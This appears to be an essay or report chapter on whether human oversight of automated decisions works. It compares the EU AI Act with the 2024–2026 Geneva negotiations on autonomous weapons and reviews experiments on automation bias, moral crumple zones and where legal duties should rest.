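| Question | Checklist | Test with recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Do they know the software's limits? | Yes: all four completed the training | They corrected 6 of the 20 mistakes |
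| Are they aware of automation bias? | Yes: a warning appears at every login | They corrected 5 of 10 mistakes when the software showed low confidence, and 1 of 10 when it showed high confidence |
| Can they override a ranking? | Yes: one click is enough | They also changed 18 of the 180 sound rankings for the worse |

The software passes every item on the checklist, but the recruiters started with 20 bad rankings and finished with 32, because they missed 14 of the bad ones and spoiled 18 good ones. This oversight is ineffective by Sterz and colleagues' definition, and the applicants would have been better off without it. Such results are plausible, since experiments have found that people both miss errors in automated outputs and override correct ones.

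Langer and colleagues point out that this kind of test takes time and expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction, which small companies rarely have. A result from one employer may not apply to another whose recruiters are more experienced or have less time. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. Recruiters may also pay more attention than usual when they know that researchers are watching.

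Testing whether recruiters notice unfairness is harder than testing whether they notice a factual mistake, such as a misread date. Researchers can plant a factual mistake and count how many recruiters notice it. But they would have to decide what a fair ranking is before they could plant an unfair one, and Langer and colleagues note that no system can satisfy all the definitions of fairness at once. A recruiter who left the ranking unchanged might have missed the problem or hold a different view of fairness.

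Even a clean result would not settle whether the provider had complied, because the Act does not say how well overseers must perform. Article 9 arguably requires the provider to set that standard. It calls for testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, and the tests must ensure that the system meets the Act's main requirements, which include human oversight. On that reading, the provider of the hiring software should have decided before the test how many of the 20 mistakes recruiters had to catch. But the provider would choose the number itself, and could choose a low one, such as 5.

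Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", particularly if auditors accept justifications that a company comes up with afterwards. Conversely, small businesses that are unsure what the law requires may avoid AI systems that might have served them well.

They suggest combining the methods, for example by calling for an empirical test when a checklist's result is not clear enough. This would fail in the hiring example, because the checklist gave a clear but wrong result. The employer's logs might be a better trigger for testing. If they record what recruiters changed, an authority could order a test wherever overseers had accepted nearly every ranking for six months. That pattern might mean that the software was excellent or that nobody was reading the applications, and a test with planted mistakes could show which.

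## What changes when a prohibition becomes a matter of degree

A company might test its reviewers with planted mistakes and find that they do more harm than good. Whether it may then stop using them depends on the form of the rule that requires them.

A threshold of control forbids any use that falls below a minimum level of human control, whatever the benefit. Under a risk-management duty, human control is one of several possible ways to reduce risk to an acceptable level, and the organisation has a reason to replace it if something else works better.

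A threshold and a risk-management duty lead to different decisions when human control is low and the expected results are good. The threshold requires the organisation to stop, while the risk-management duty allows it to continue if the remaining risk is acceptable. Both rules can require more control in some settings than in others, so that variation does not distinguish them.

### Ten thousand decisions

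The figures in this example are invented. A machine makes 10,000 decisions and gets 400 wrong. If people review every decision, they correct 120 of the errors but also overturn 96 decisions that were right, which leaves 376 errors. If a second program checks the machine's work instead, 300 errors remain.

If every error is equally serious, the automatic check is the better choice on risk alone, because it leaves 76 fewer errors than human review. But if a threshold requires a person to review each decision, the organisation cannot rely on the check alone.

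The threshold still allows the organisation to run the check and then have people review the results. If the reviewers again correct 30 per cent of the errors and spoil 1 per cent of the sound decisions, they would fix 90 of the 300 remaining errors and spoil 97 of the 9,700 sound decisions, leaving 307 errors.

| Arrangement | Errors left | Under a threshold requiring human review |
|---|---|---|
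| Machine alone | 400 | Forbidden |
| Human review | 376 | Allowed |
| Automatic check, then human review | 307 | Allowed |
| Automatic check | 300 | Forbidden |

The threshold therefore adds 7 errors in 10,000, not 76. Someone who values human judgement for its own sake might think that few enough to accept in decisions about job applications. If each error were a death, the increase would be much harder to defend.

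Risk reasoning also leads to a different conclusion as machines improve. With these reviewers, human review removes more errors than it adds only while the machine makes more than about 323 errors in 10,000 decisions. Below that rate, a duty concerned only with risk becomes a reason to remove the reviewers. A threshold does not change with the machine's accuracy. Article 36's argument about attacks does not depend on accuracy either, so it requires a threshold. Someone who wanted human control only because today's machines make mistakes could accept a risk-management duty.

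Counting errors is a crude way to measure risk, which the AI Act defines by severity as well as probability. Suppose an ordinary error causes one unit of harm and each of the 120 errors that reviewers catch would cause two. The machine alone then causes 520 units of harm, and human review reduces that to 376. The automatic check reduces it to 390 if it removes both kinds of error in proportion. Because human review now leaves less harm than the check, the organisation has a reason to keep its reviewers even without a threshold. But it would have to know which errors they catch, and it can't learn that from a simple error count.

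A threshold can also fail badly. If the reviewers approve everything without reading it, a person has formally reviewed each decision, but all 400 errors remain. In a statement to the Group of Governmental Experts, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024) warned that if states did not clarify what human control means, developers would build weapons with oversight that was "meaningful" only in name. Such oversight would make the weapons look lawful without working as a failsafe. GCSP wanted the human to understand the context and to have the mental and physical capacity to question what the system suggests or does. A threshold that required this would exclude reviewers who read nothing, but an inspector would have to find out what each reviewer had understood, which is much harder than counting signatures.

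### A compulsory minimum in the AI Act

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act require some human oversight of a high-risk system however accurate it is, so the Act does not base oversight purely on risk. If the 10,000 decisions were rankings of job applicants, an employer could not lawfully rely on the automatic check without a human overseer.

The Act lets the amount of human oversight vary with the risk, above a minimum that Article 14 sets for the product and the organisation. Apart from the two-person check on certain biometric matches, Article 14 does not require a person to look at any particular decision. One trained person who examined a sample of 500 decisions and could stop the software might be enough.

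This minimum stops a provider from arguing that its software is so good that nobody needs to be able to override it. But an employer whose reviewers leave 307 errors where the check alone leaves 300 has a good argument for having humans review only a small sample of decisions instead of all of them. That argument would be irrelevant under a threshold that applied to each decision.

### From a ban to "should ensure"

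The Geneva drafts on autonomous weapons show a similar change within a single negotiation. The change is easier to follow there than in a comparison of weapons law with product law, because the chair and much of the vocabulary stayed the same.

In 2024 the campaigners' rule was close to the centre of the text. A draft dated 26 July counted a weapon as autonomous even if it required nominal human input after activation. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) welcomed this as a protection against loopholes. The comments also stated the threshold that any weapon or practice in the use of force that lacks meaningful human control "must not be permitted".

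According to Digital Watch's summary, the November 2024 version prohibited the use of lethal autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. The NGO Article 36, in its briefing *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, described the version's rules on control as having two tiers, a positive obligation and a prohibition, and judged that this structure had wide support.

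By 18 December 2025 the prohibition had gone. The GGE on LAWS draft of that date prohibits the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot comply with IHL for some other reason. It also prohibits attacks on civilians, and the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires. None of these prohibitions mentions human control. A later paragraph describes control as "needed" to ensure compliance with the law, and another provides that states "should ensure" it through measures that include:

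- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- a safeguard against the system significantly changing its own mission parameters;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or neutralises itself;
- confinement to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

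Suppose the munition that searches a coast for radars for six hours has no off switch and no self-destruct mechanism. Under the November 2024 version, a critic could argue that it operates without context-appropriate control, and if the critic was right, nobody could lawfully use it. Under the December 2025 version, the missing switch would mean only that the army had ignored a recommended measure. The prohibition would apply only if the army could not anticipate and limit the munition's effects to the extent that IHL requires. An army that knew the coast well might be able to do so.

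The ban on weapons with uncontrollable effects therefore covers some of the weapons that the missing ban would have covered, because nobody can control a weapon that nobody can predict. But it does not cover a predictable weapon that strikes one target after another without anyone having judged the later strikes, which was the case that had most concerned Article 36.

On 28 January 2026 the chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained his changes to observers. Acheson (2026) recorded in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the chair had streamlined the paragraphs on prohibitions and obligations to avoid duplication. He had also moved human control from the part on existing IHL to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. That move arguably helped the campaigners, because it presented control as more than a restatement of existing law.

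Governments disagree about whether IHL requires human control. A state that thinks it does not would not read the general prohibition on weapons that cannot comply with IHL as covering weapons without human control. A drafter might well have thought a separate ban on these weapons redundant, because if such weapons can never comply, the general prohibition already covers them.

### Why "should" makes the difference

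Later in the drafting, in January 2026, Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit prohibition on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. It would accept either that term or "context-appropriate human judgment and control". It acknowledged that the December text contained positive obligations on human control, but objected that the text "does not make clear that a lack of such control warrants a prohibition".

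A positive obligation can be as strict as a prohibition. A commander who must ensure human control whenever the weapon is in use may not use it without that control. Article 36 could therefore propose a positive obligation in 2014 and expect it to rule out weapons that operate without control. Turning the November ban into a duty would not by itself have weakened it.

The word "should" weakens the duty to a recommendation. The draft also introduces its list of measures with "inter alia" ("among other things"), so it does not settle which measures are enough. An army that limits where a weapon operates and for how long, but cannot deactivate it, could not tell from the list whether it has sufficient control. If the draft set a threshold, somebody would have to answer that question before the army used the weapon.

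Human Rights Watch's proposal was narrower than the rule Article 36 had stated in 2024. It applied to weapons that inherently lack human control, meaning weapons that nobody could control however they used them. The radar munition is probably not one, since a commander could keep it under close control by launching it for twenty minutes over an empty headland. Article 36's rule also covered a "practice in the use of force", so it could forbid the six-hour mission without banning the munition.

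### The final week of drafting

The chair circulated a draft of the Group's final report on 7 July 2026. As the ICRC described it in August, the draft had four paragraphs of prohibitions, followed by a requirement for human judgement and control with four sets of practical measures. It still had no prohibition that applied when human control was lacking.

The July draft was stronger than the December version in one respect. It restored predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, which the December version had dropped from the November 2024 text. In January, Human Rights Watch had asked for their return, arguing that human control could not be meaningful without them. The ICRC thought that, together with the ban on uncontrollable effects, they put the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

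In its 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it. It still wanted a ban on weapons that target people, but was willing to leave that for treaty negotiations.

Delegates did not agree on whether the measures for ensuring control were compulsory. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of their debate, records Bangladesh's complaint that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" risked "turning essential safeguards into options". Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations and wanted them to depend on the context. The ICRC considered all of them necessary for every autonomous weapon, although the details would vary.

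The ICRC added that the measures were already general and set no specific thresholds, such as a maximum area or running time. On its view, then, an army would have to limit the area but could decide how large it should be. Article 14 sets a similar minimum, which a state would fail to meet if it set no limit but might meet with a very generous one.

Singapore gave the best practical argument against a stricter rule. Ireland had proposed that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore objected that incoming threats can reach an air-defence system within seconds, too fast for a human to intervene meaningfully. A treaty could exempt air defence and keep the strict rule elsewhere. But the Group had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, and a general phrase was easier to agree on than a list of exceptions.

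The chair's suggestion to replace "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment" also caused a dispute. Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest that people had to control the system continuously. In its view, people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Britain argued that human mechanisms of control are only part of the controls that compliance with IHL may require. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" to modify both nouns.

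The order matters if only the judgment has to be human, because software could then supply much of the control. The automatic check from the numerical example would count as a form of control. But Greece thought the new text made clear that humans exercise the control.

### "Shall", "should" or nothing

On Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair presented another draft. He had deleted a paragraph that covered, among other things, the manufacture of weapons. The corresponding paragraph in the December version had required states not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons they could not use lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript of that day, some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty. The chair thought "should" might water down existing obligations, so he left the matter to possible future negotiations.

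He had a point, because telling states that they "should" obey a rule that already binds them can make the rule look optional, so saying nothing is safer. But the delegations did not agree that any binding rule required human control. Leaving human control out would have protected no settled obligation, and "should" at least recorded that it was desirable.

The deletion had some benefit for campaigners because it removed an exception that some observers had called a loophole, as Acheson reported. The December paragraph had allowed states to keep and acquire small numbers of otherwise unusable weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. Austria, Belgium and Brazil still regretted losing the paragraph.

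Several delegations thought the text could not be cut any further. Switzerland called it a minimum basis for moving forward, and Belgium said that "the only way to build from here is up". The United States was satisfied with the balance between prohibitions and regulation, but still wanted the text to describe legal principles correctly and make clear where something was not law. Under this approach, if a government denies that IHL requires human control, the report may recommend control but may not present it as the law.

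According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the adopted report also dropped predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, along with references to ethics and design. Another United Nations transcript records that at least one delegation had offered a compromise, accepting the terms "predictable" and "explainable" with a qualifier such as "adequately". The chair had noted on the Thursday that some delegations did not see such terms as agreed language in IHL.

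The text still required that people be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. The chair had explained that it should ensure only that understanding is possible, because actual understanding is difficult to ensure. Article 14 likewise requires a provider only to make oversight possible.

The main changes can be set side by side:

| Text | Human control | Predictability and explainability |
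|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Use without it prohibited | Included |
| December 2025 | "Needed"; states "should ensure" it | Dropped |
| July 2026 draft | A requirement, with measures | Restored |
| Report adopted on 4 September 2026 | A requirement of "control and human judgment", with measures | Dropped again |

### What the Group adopted

All 128 parties to the convention joined the consensus late on 4 September, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). The following week, the chair presented the report to a preparatory meeting and, according to the United Nations transcript, described a "requirement" of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. "Requirement" is firmer than the December draft's "should". But the chair described control as a means of complying with other rules,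 so a state could still argue that an attack that follows those rules is lawful without such control.

Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye told the meeting that it would join the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new legal obligations. It took "must" in the text to describe only the duties a state already has. It also pointed out that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I. The campaigners rely on Article 57 of that treaty for a commander's duties in each attack. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye added that the references to control and human judgment should not be read as requiring constant direct control.

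Türkiye's statement makes the report weak evidence of a new rule, though it does not settle what the text means for other governments. If someone later argued that states accepted in 2026 that weapons without human control are unlawful, Türkiye could cite its statement, and other governments could reply that the report was not a treaty, as France and Portugal both said during the session.

The definition of an autonomous weapon may have moved in the opposite direction. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, whereas the adopted one covers a combination of weapons and technology "operating together". Writing in EJIL: Talk!, Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under the old wording the station would not have been part of the weapon. Under the new wording, sensors and analytical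 software spread across a network might count as parts of an autonomous weapon because they can help find and strike a target. States might then have to review the legality of that equipment as well.

The chair thought the new phrase meant the same as the old one, but Sari doubts it. If Sari is right, the Group widened the range of equipment under discussion after dropping the ban that would have mattered most for that equipment. Governments may find this easy to accept, because a broad definition restricts them little when few prohibitions depend on it.

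### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Group recommended that the convention's Review Conference endorse its work and decide by consensus how to continue. Austria, which wanted negotiations on a protocol, had warned in September that another mandate merely to deliberate would not resolve the outstanding issues.

The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Whether that accord will be binding is still undecided. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Channel NewsAsia, 2026) attributed the watered-down result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

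Governments will therefore spend up to two more years drafting rules on human control without knowing whether they are writing law or guidance. The dispute over "shall" suggests that a government may object to strict language because it could later become binding, while a supporter of a treaty may object to loose language for the same reason. If the parties first decided on guidance, they might agree on precise limits more quickly, though an army could ignore them. Each word would matter more in a treaty, and consensus would be harder to reach.

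The conference did not rule out a threshold. A later draft could again prohibit the use of weapons without context-appropriate control, or set a minimum for particular weapons and missions. But under the consensus rule, a single party can block either provision.

### Bright lines that survive

Neither field has given up on outright prohibitions. The weapons drafts kept their bans based on IHL, and Article 5 of the AI Act bans a list of practices, among them:

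- manipulating people in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm;
- certain kinds of social scoring;
- building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV footage;
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

A company cannot make the practices that Article 5 prohibits lawful by managing the risk well, and usually cannot do so by adding human control. An employer that used software to read emotions from its employees' faces would break Article 5 even if a manager carefully reviewed every result. If an employer instead used an ordinary ranking system to reject thousands of applicants and nobody looked at the rankings, it would not break Article 5 for that reason, but it would have to answer for its oversight under Article 26.

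Two provisions on policing in Article 5 come closer to a rule about control. The first bans AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, but it does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The second restricts live facial recognition by police in public places to narrow cases, and even in those cases it forbids basing a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person solely on the system's output.

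These provisions forbid relying entirely on a machine in a particular setting, however accurate it is. EU lawmakers were therefore able to write a rule like Article 36's when they considered the stakes high enough. But the word "solely" raises the old problem of nominal control. If an officer glances at a facial recognition match and approves it, a court would have to decide whether the officer contributed anything to the decision.

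Most of Article 5 avoids this difficulty because it defines prohibited practices by what a system does or what people use it for. An inspector can usually establish whether software scores emotions without investigating what a reviewer understood. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people has the same advantage. This may help to explain why a clear prohibition is easier to maintain when it concerns a practice or a type of target than when it concerns the absence of human control. Such prohibitions can't replace a requirement for human control, since a system can avoid every prohibited practice and still operate with no human judging what it does.

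### Whether there was a line to lose

Defenders of the Geneva outcome can reply that governments never agreed to ban weapons for lacking human control, so they cannot have lost such a ban. The procedure supports them, because the chair presented the rolling text on the explicit understanding that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", according to a United Nations document. The November 2024 ban was part of a draft and never bound any army. Article 36 had conceded in 2013 that existing law contained no express rule of this kind.

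The 2026 report looks like progress compared with the parties' earlier agreements. In 2019 the Group concluded that human judgement is "essential" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law, according to Digital Watch. The 2026 report adds human control to judgement and lists measures for exercising both. The Group had already recommended some of these measures in 2023, including limits on targets, duration and the scope of operations. But in 2026 it also agreed on a definition, which it had lacked for years.

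The reply is correct about the law, and it is even stronger in the EU, because the Commission's 2021 proposal was already based on levels of risk. Article 14 did not replace an existing legal threshold that covered every high-risk decision.

The reply is less convincing about what campaigners could hope to achieve. Human Rights Watch judged that the adopted report did not fully reflect the Group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. As long as the draft contained a ban, a government that opposed it had to ask for its removal and could expect others to ask why. Supporters must now propose the ban again, and an opponent can answer that the Group has already reached consensus without it.

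## Whether the duty should rest on the operator or the organisation

Article 36 addressed its ban on attacks without human control to the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack. The AI Act places its duty to reduce risk on organisations, and its fines do not apply to the employee who does the overseeing. Who bears the duty matters most when that employee has missed something.

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to check whether claimants earn too much to qualify. When a cleaner applies, the software counts the wages of another woman with the same name as hers and recommends a refusal. A caseworker approves the refusal, though she could have rejected the recommendation with one click. The caseworker has 105 claims to decide in a seven-hour day, or four minutes for each, and phoning an employer to check a wage takes twenty minutes.

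### What the organisation decides

The agency chose the software, trained the caseworker, set her quota, and decided how her manager would react if she finished only eighty claims. If those choices left her unable to notice the mistake, she had control in name only, and a duty that rests on her alone requires something that only the agency could make possible.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and of interface design second. *From model failure to system harm*, a paper on medical AI, takes much the same view. It cites work arguing that, besides being present, a clinician needs the knowledge to judge the output, enough spare attention to think about it, the authority to decide and a real opportunity to step in. A hospital or an agency supplies most of these through rotas, training and job descriptions.

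The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations that an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort. The task was very different from deciding a benefit claim, but employers control how much effort a correction takes. If an agency requires caseworkers to give a written reason for overriding the software but not for accepting its advice, it makes accepting the advice easier.

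### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car is designed to crumple in a crash, absorbing the force to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies this image to people who work with complex automated systems. When such a system fails, the nearest operator may absorb the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over what happened. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects a person, a moral crumple zone protects the technology, which continues to look faultless at the operator's expense.

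One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve then opened and stuck, so cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because a worker had left another valve closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the water level from a tank that stayed full throughout. They believed there was too much water and switched off the remaining backup pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted.

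Newspaper headlines blamed human error, meaning the operators' errors and not those of the managers or designers. A presidential commission wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor, "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but they were acting on misleading readings in a control room that other people had designed. The plant's managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble but had kept the reactor running, and they had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

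Elish draws on news coverage and official reports of a few famous accidents. These show how the public can misplace blame, but not how often it does, and she does not examine how courts assign liability. But the caseworker is in a similar position to the operators in those accidents. If the cleaner's story reached a newspaper, the agency could truthfully say that a member of staff had reviewed the claim.

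### Forty-one policies

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thought governments were writing this excuse into their rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He found that the vast majority of research gave no reason to think people could do what these policies required of them.

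People have erred both by accepting a machine's output and by overriding it. Police officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which put more people in jail. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. The right to override a machine therefore guarantees little, since people may use it at the wrong times.

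Green also complains that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt bad software and to escape responsibility for it. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, as did the police chief, who called the investigation sloppy. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The officers should have investigated properly, but their superiors had given them a tool that the chief himself had admitted was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

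His reading of the research may be too gloomy about professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and no such bias in four. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who earned more by working quickly and had no stake in questions such as whether a stranger would reoffend. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did a task from their own job. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, found no sign that they rely too heavily on risk scores. The first field experiment of reasonable size, with 1,891 cases, found that giving judges the scores had no effect on the main outcomes.

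These results weaken the claim that people simply obey machines. They give less support to the idea that oversight is an effective safeguard, because a judge who pays little attention to the software may still decide badly.

### Recruiters and bankers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the experiment most relevant to the AI Act, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In the summer of 2023, the centre recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

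About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

| Advice | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
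| Fair model | No clear preference | Bias not reduced |
| Generic model | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one, but they followed neither very closely. Even when the software graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always taking its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, rather than automation bias.

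This result is more troubling for human oversight than mindless approval would have been, because a manager checking for automatic approval would have seen people frequently overriding the software, yet their choices still reflected its bias towards men. Detecting that bias meant comparing the choices of hundreds of people, which is a job for an organisation rather than an individual operator. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for policymakers, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

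In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Only thirteen people, all volunteers, took part in these interviews and workshops, so their answers are suggestive at best.

The experiment can show that neither professional experience nor an explicit warning reliably filters out discriminatory advice, but not how much discrimination a real personnel department would produce. The professionals knew only six facts about each applicant and did not meet any of them. They had no colleagues to consult and no employer who might face a lawsuit, and adding up numbers is a poor substitute for a year's work.

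### Cadets, radiologists and nurses

Training may help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft and then identified it as friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

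In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the machine's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 per cent after adjusting for differences between the groups. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested.

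Kahn and colleagues found no such advantage when the AI was right, so learning not to trust a machine too much apparently does not teach people when to trust it. Both groups did not follow correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, though some participants may have felt sure of their first answer.

The comparison can't prove that West Point's training made the difference, because cadets are a selected group, knew more about AI, and took the test three years after the public did. Also, nobody's life depended on the answers. Kahn and colleagues add that if an army's standard procedures call for more trust in software than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from senior decisions, and no amount of vigilance training for individual soldiers will remove them.

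Medical studies test people on tasks closer to their daily work, and the figures vary widely. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in twenty images, first alone and again two weeks later with AI advice. In about 7 per cent of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct assessment. The advice still improved their performance overall, so withdrawing such software could leave patients worse off.

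*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that produced far worse results. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the product, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers the figure fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made nearly a third of the later ones wrong, so the percentages are a poor guide to what would happen in an ordinary clinic. But a real product could also earn trust by performing well until it meets a kind of case that it handles badly.

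Asking staff whether they trust the software would not settle the matter. In a small experiment, mostly with nurses, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. They may have found the advice plausible or too hard to check. In another study, 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice.

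Explaining an AI's output does not easily solve the problem either. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this loss.

More time might not solve the problem either. Rosbach and colleagues found that a time limit did not make wrong reversals more frequent, though it made the resulting errors larger. But their experts could examine the whole image in front of them. The caseworker needs twenty minutes on the phone to find out something that is not on her screen, and her quota rules out that check.

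How often overseers fail depends on the task, their experience and how much effort checking takes, so none of these experiments gives a general rate. An employer can measure or change most of these factors, but the caseworker can change hardly any of them during a shift.

### Air defence before the AI Act

The record of air-defence systems suggests that human oversight was already nominal in weapons before lawmakers extended it to offices. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 of these systems, which detect and shoot down aircraft and missiles, and studied how crews worked with four that had been involved in shooting down civilian or friendly aircraft. As machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision. They had little to do most of the time and an impossibly complex job when something went wrong. Bode and Watts conclude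 that the operators are unintentionally "set up to fail".

In 2003, an American Patriot battery in Iraq shot down a British Tornado jet that the system had mistaken for an enemy missile. A person had to make the final decision to launch, but E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* explains that the crew lacked the information to doubt the system's output. Like the caseworker, they had little basis for refusing. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the Patriots had been given too much autonomy.

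Crews can also reject a system's output when it is correct. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on its own judgement instead.

It is harder to establish how long soldiers spend checking targets that AI has proposed. In Gaza, Israel used a system called Lavender to recommend targets, and according to early reports, operators decided on a strike within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably incorrect. Citing later coverage in the *Washington Post*, they attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. If they are right, the most important decision was where commanders set the threshold, and a slower operator applying the same threshold might have approved many of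 the same strikes.

The American Maven Smart System reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days during the 2026 war with Iran. Before that, an army unit of twenty people had used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that needed more than two thousand. Neither figure measures how carefully anyone examined a target, but a much smaller staff leaves fewer people who might notice a mistake.

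Bode and Watts chose systems that had failed, so their cases can't show how often air-defence crews lose real control. But the transfer to civilian law can't have created the problem, because the Tornado crash came ten years before Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" and two decades before the AI Act.

They also argue that armies have come to treat a reduced human role as normal without openly deciding to. Their remedy differs from Green's. They think control at the moment of use matters most, and want international law to require that operators understand the situation and how the system selects targets, and can scrutinise what it proposes. Such a rule would keep the operator's role but make the army responsible for it, since the army's compliance would depend on what its operators can do.

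Some military systems could not meet those conditions. An essay in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that human control is sometimes impossible, and sometimes an illusion that distracts from better solutions. If a ship's defences must react faster than a person can, a duty on the operator would be pointless, and only the people who design and deploy those defences could bear it.

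### If nobody has to refuse

Placing the duty on the organisation alone could weaken human review. Only a person can look at the cleaner's claim and feel uneasy about it, and the caseworker has less reason to look if the agency alone is legally responsible for mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, and Green himself cites evidence that automation weakens operators' sense of responsibility.

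Elish describes a case in which the operators were not blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians saw a message suggesting that no dose had been given, so they gave another. The press blamed the computer, and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. This was much fairer than blaming the technicians. But the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used the accidents to illustrate the "problem of many hands". So many programmers and executives had contributed to the machine that it was hard to tell what any of them was responsible for, so a company can pay damages while everyone in it believes that somebody else should have caught the error.

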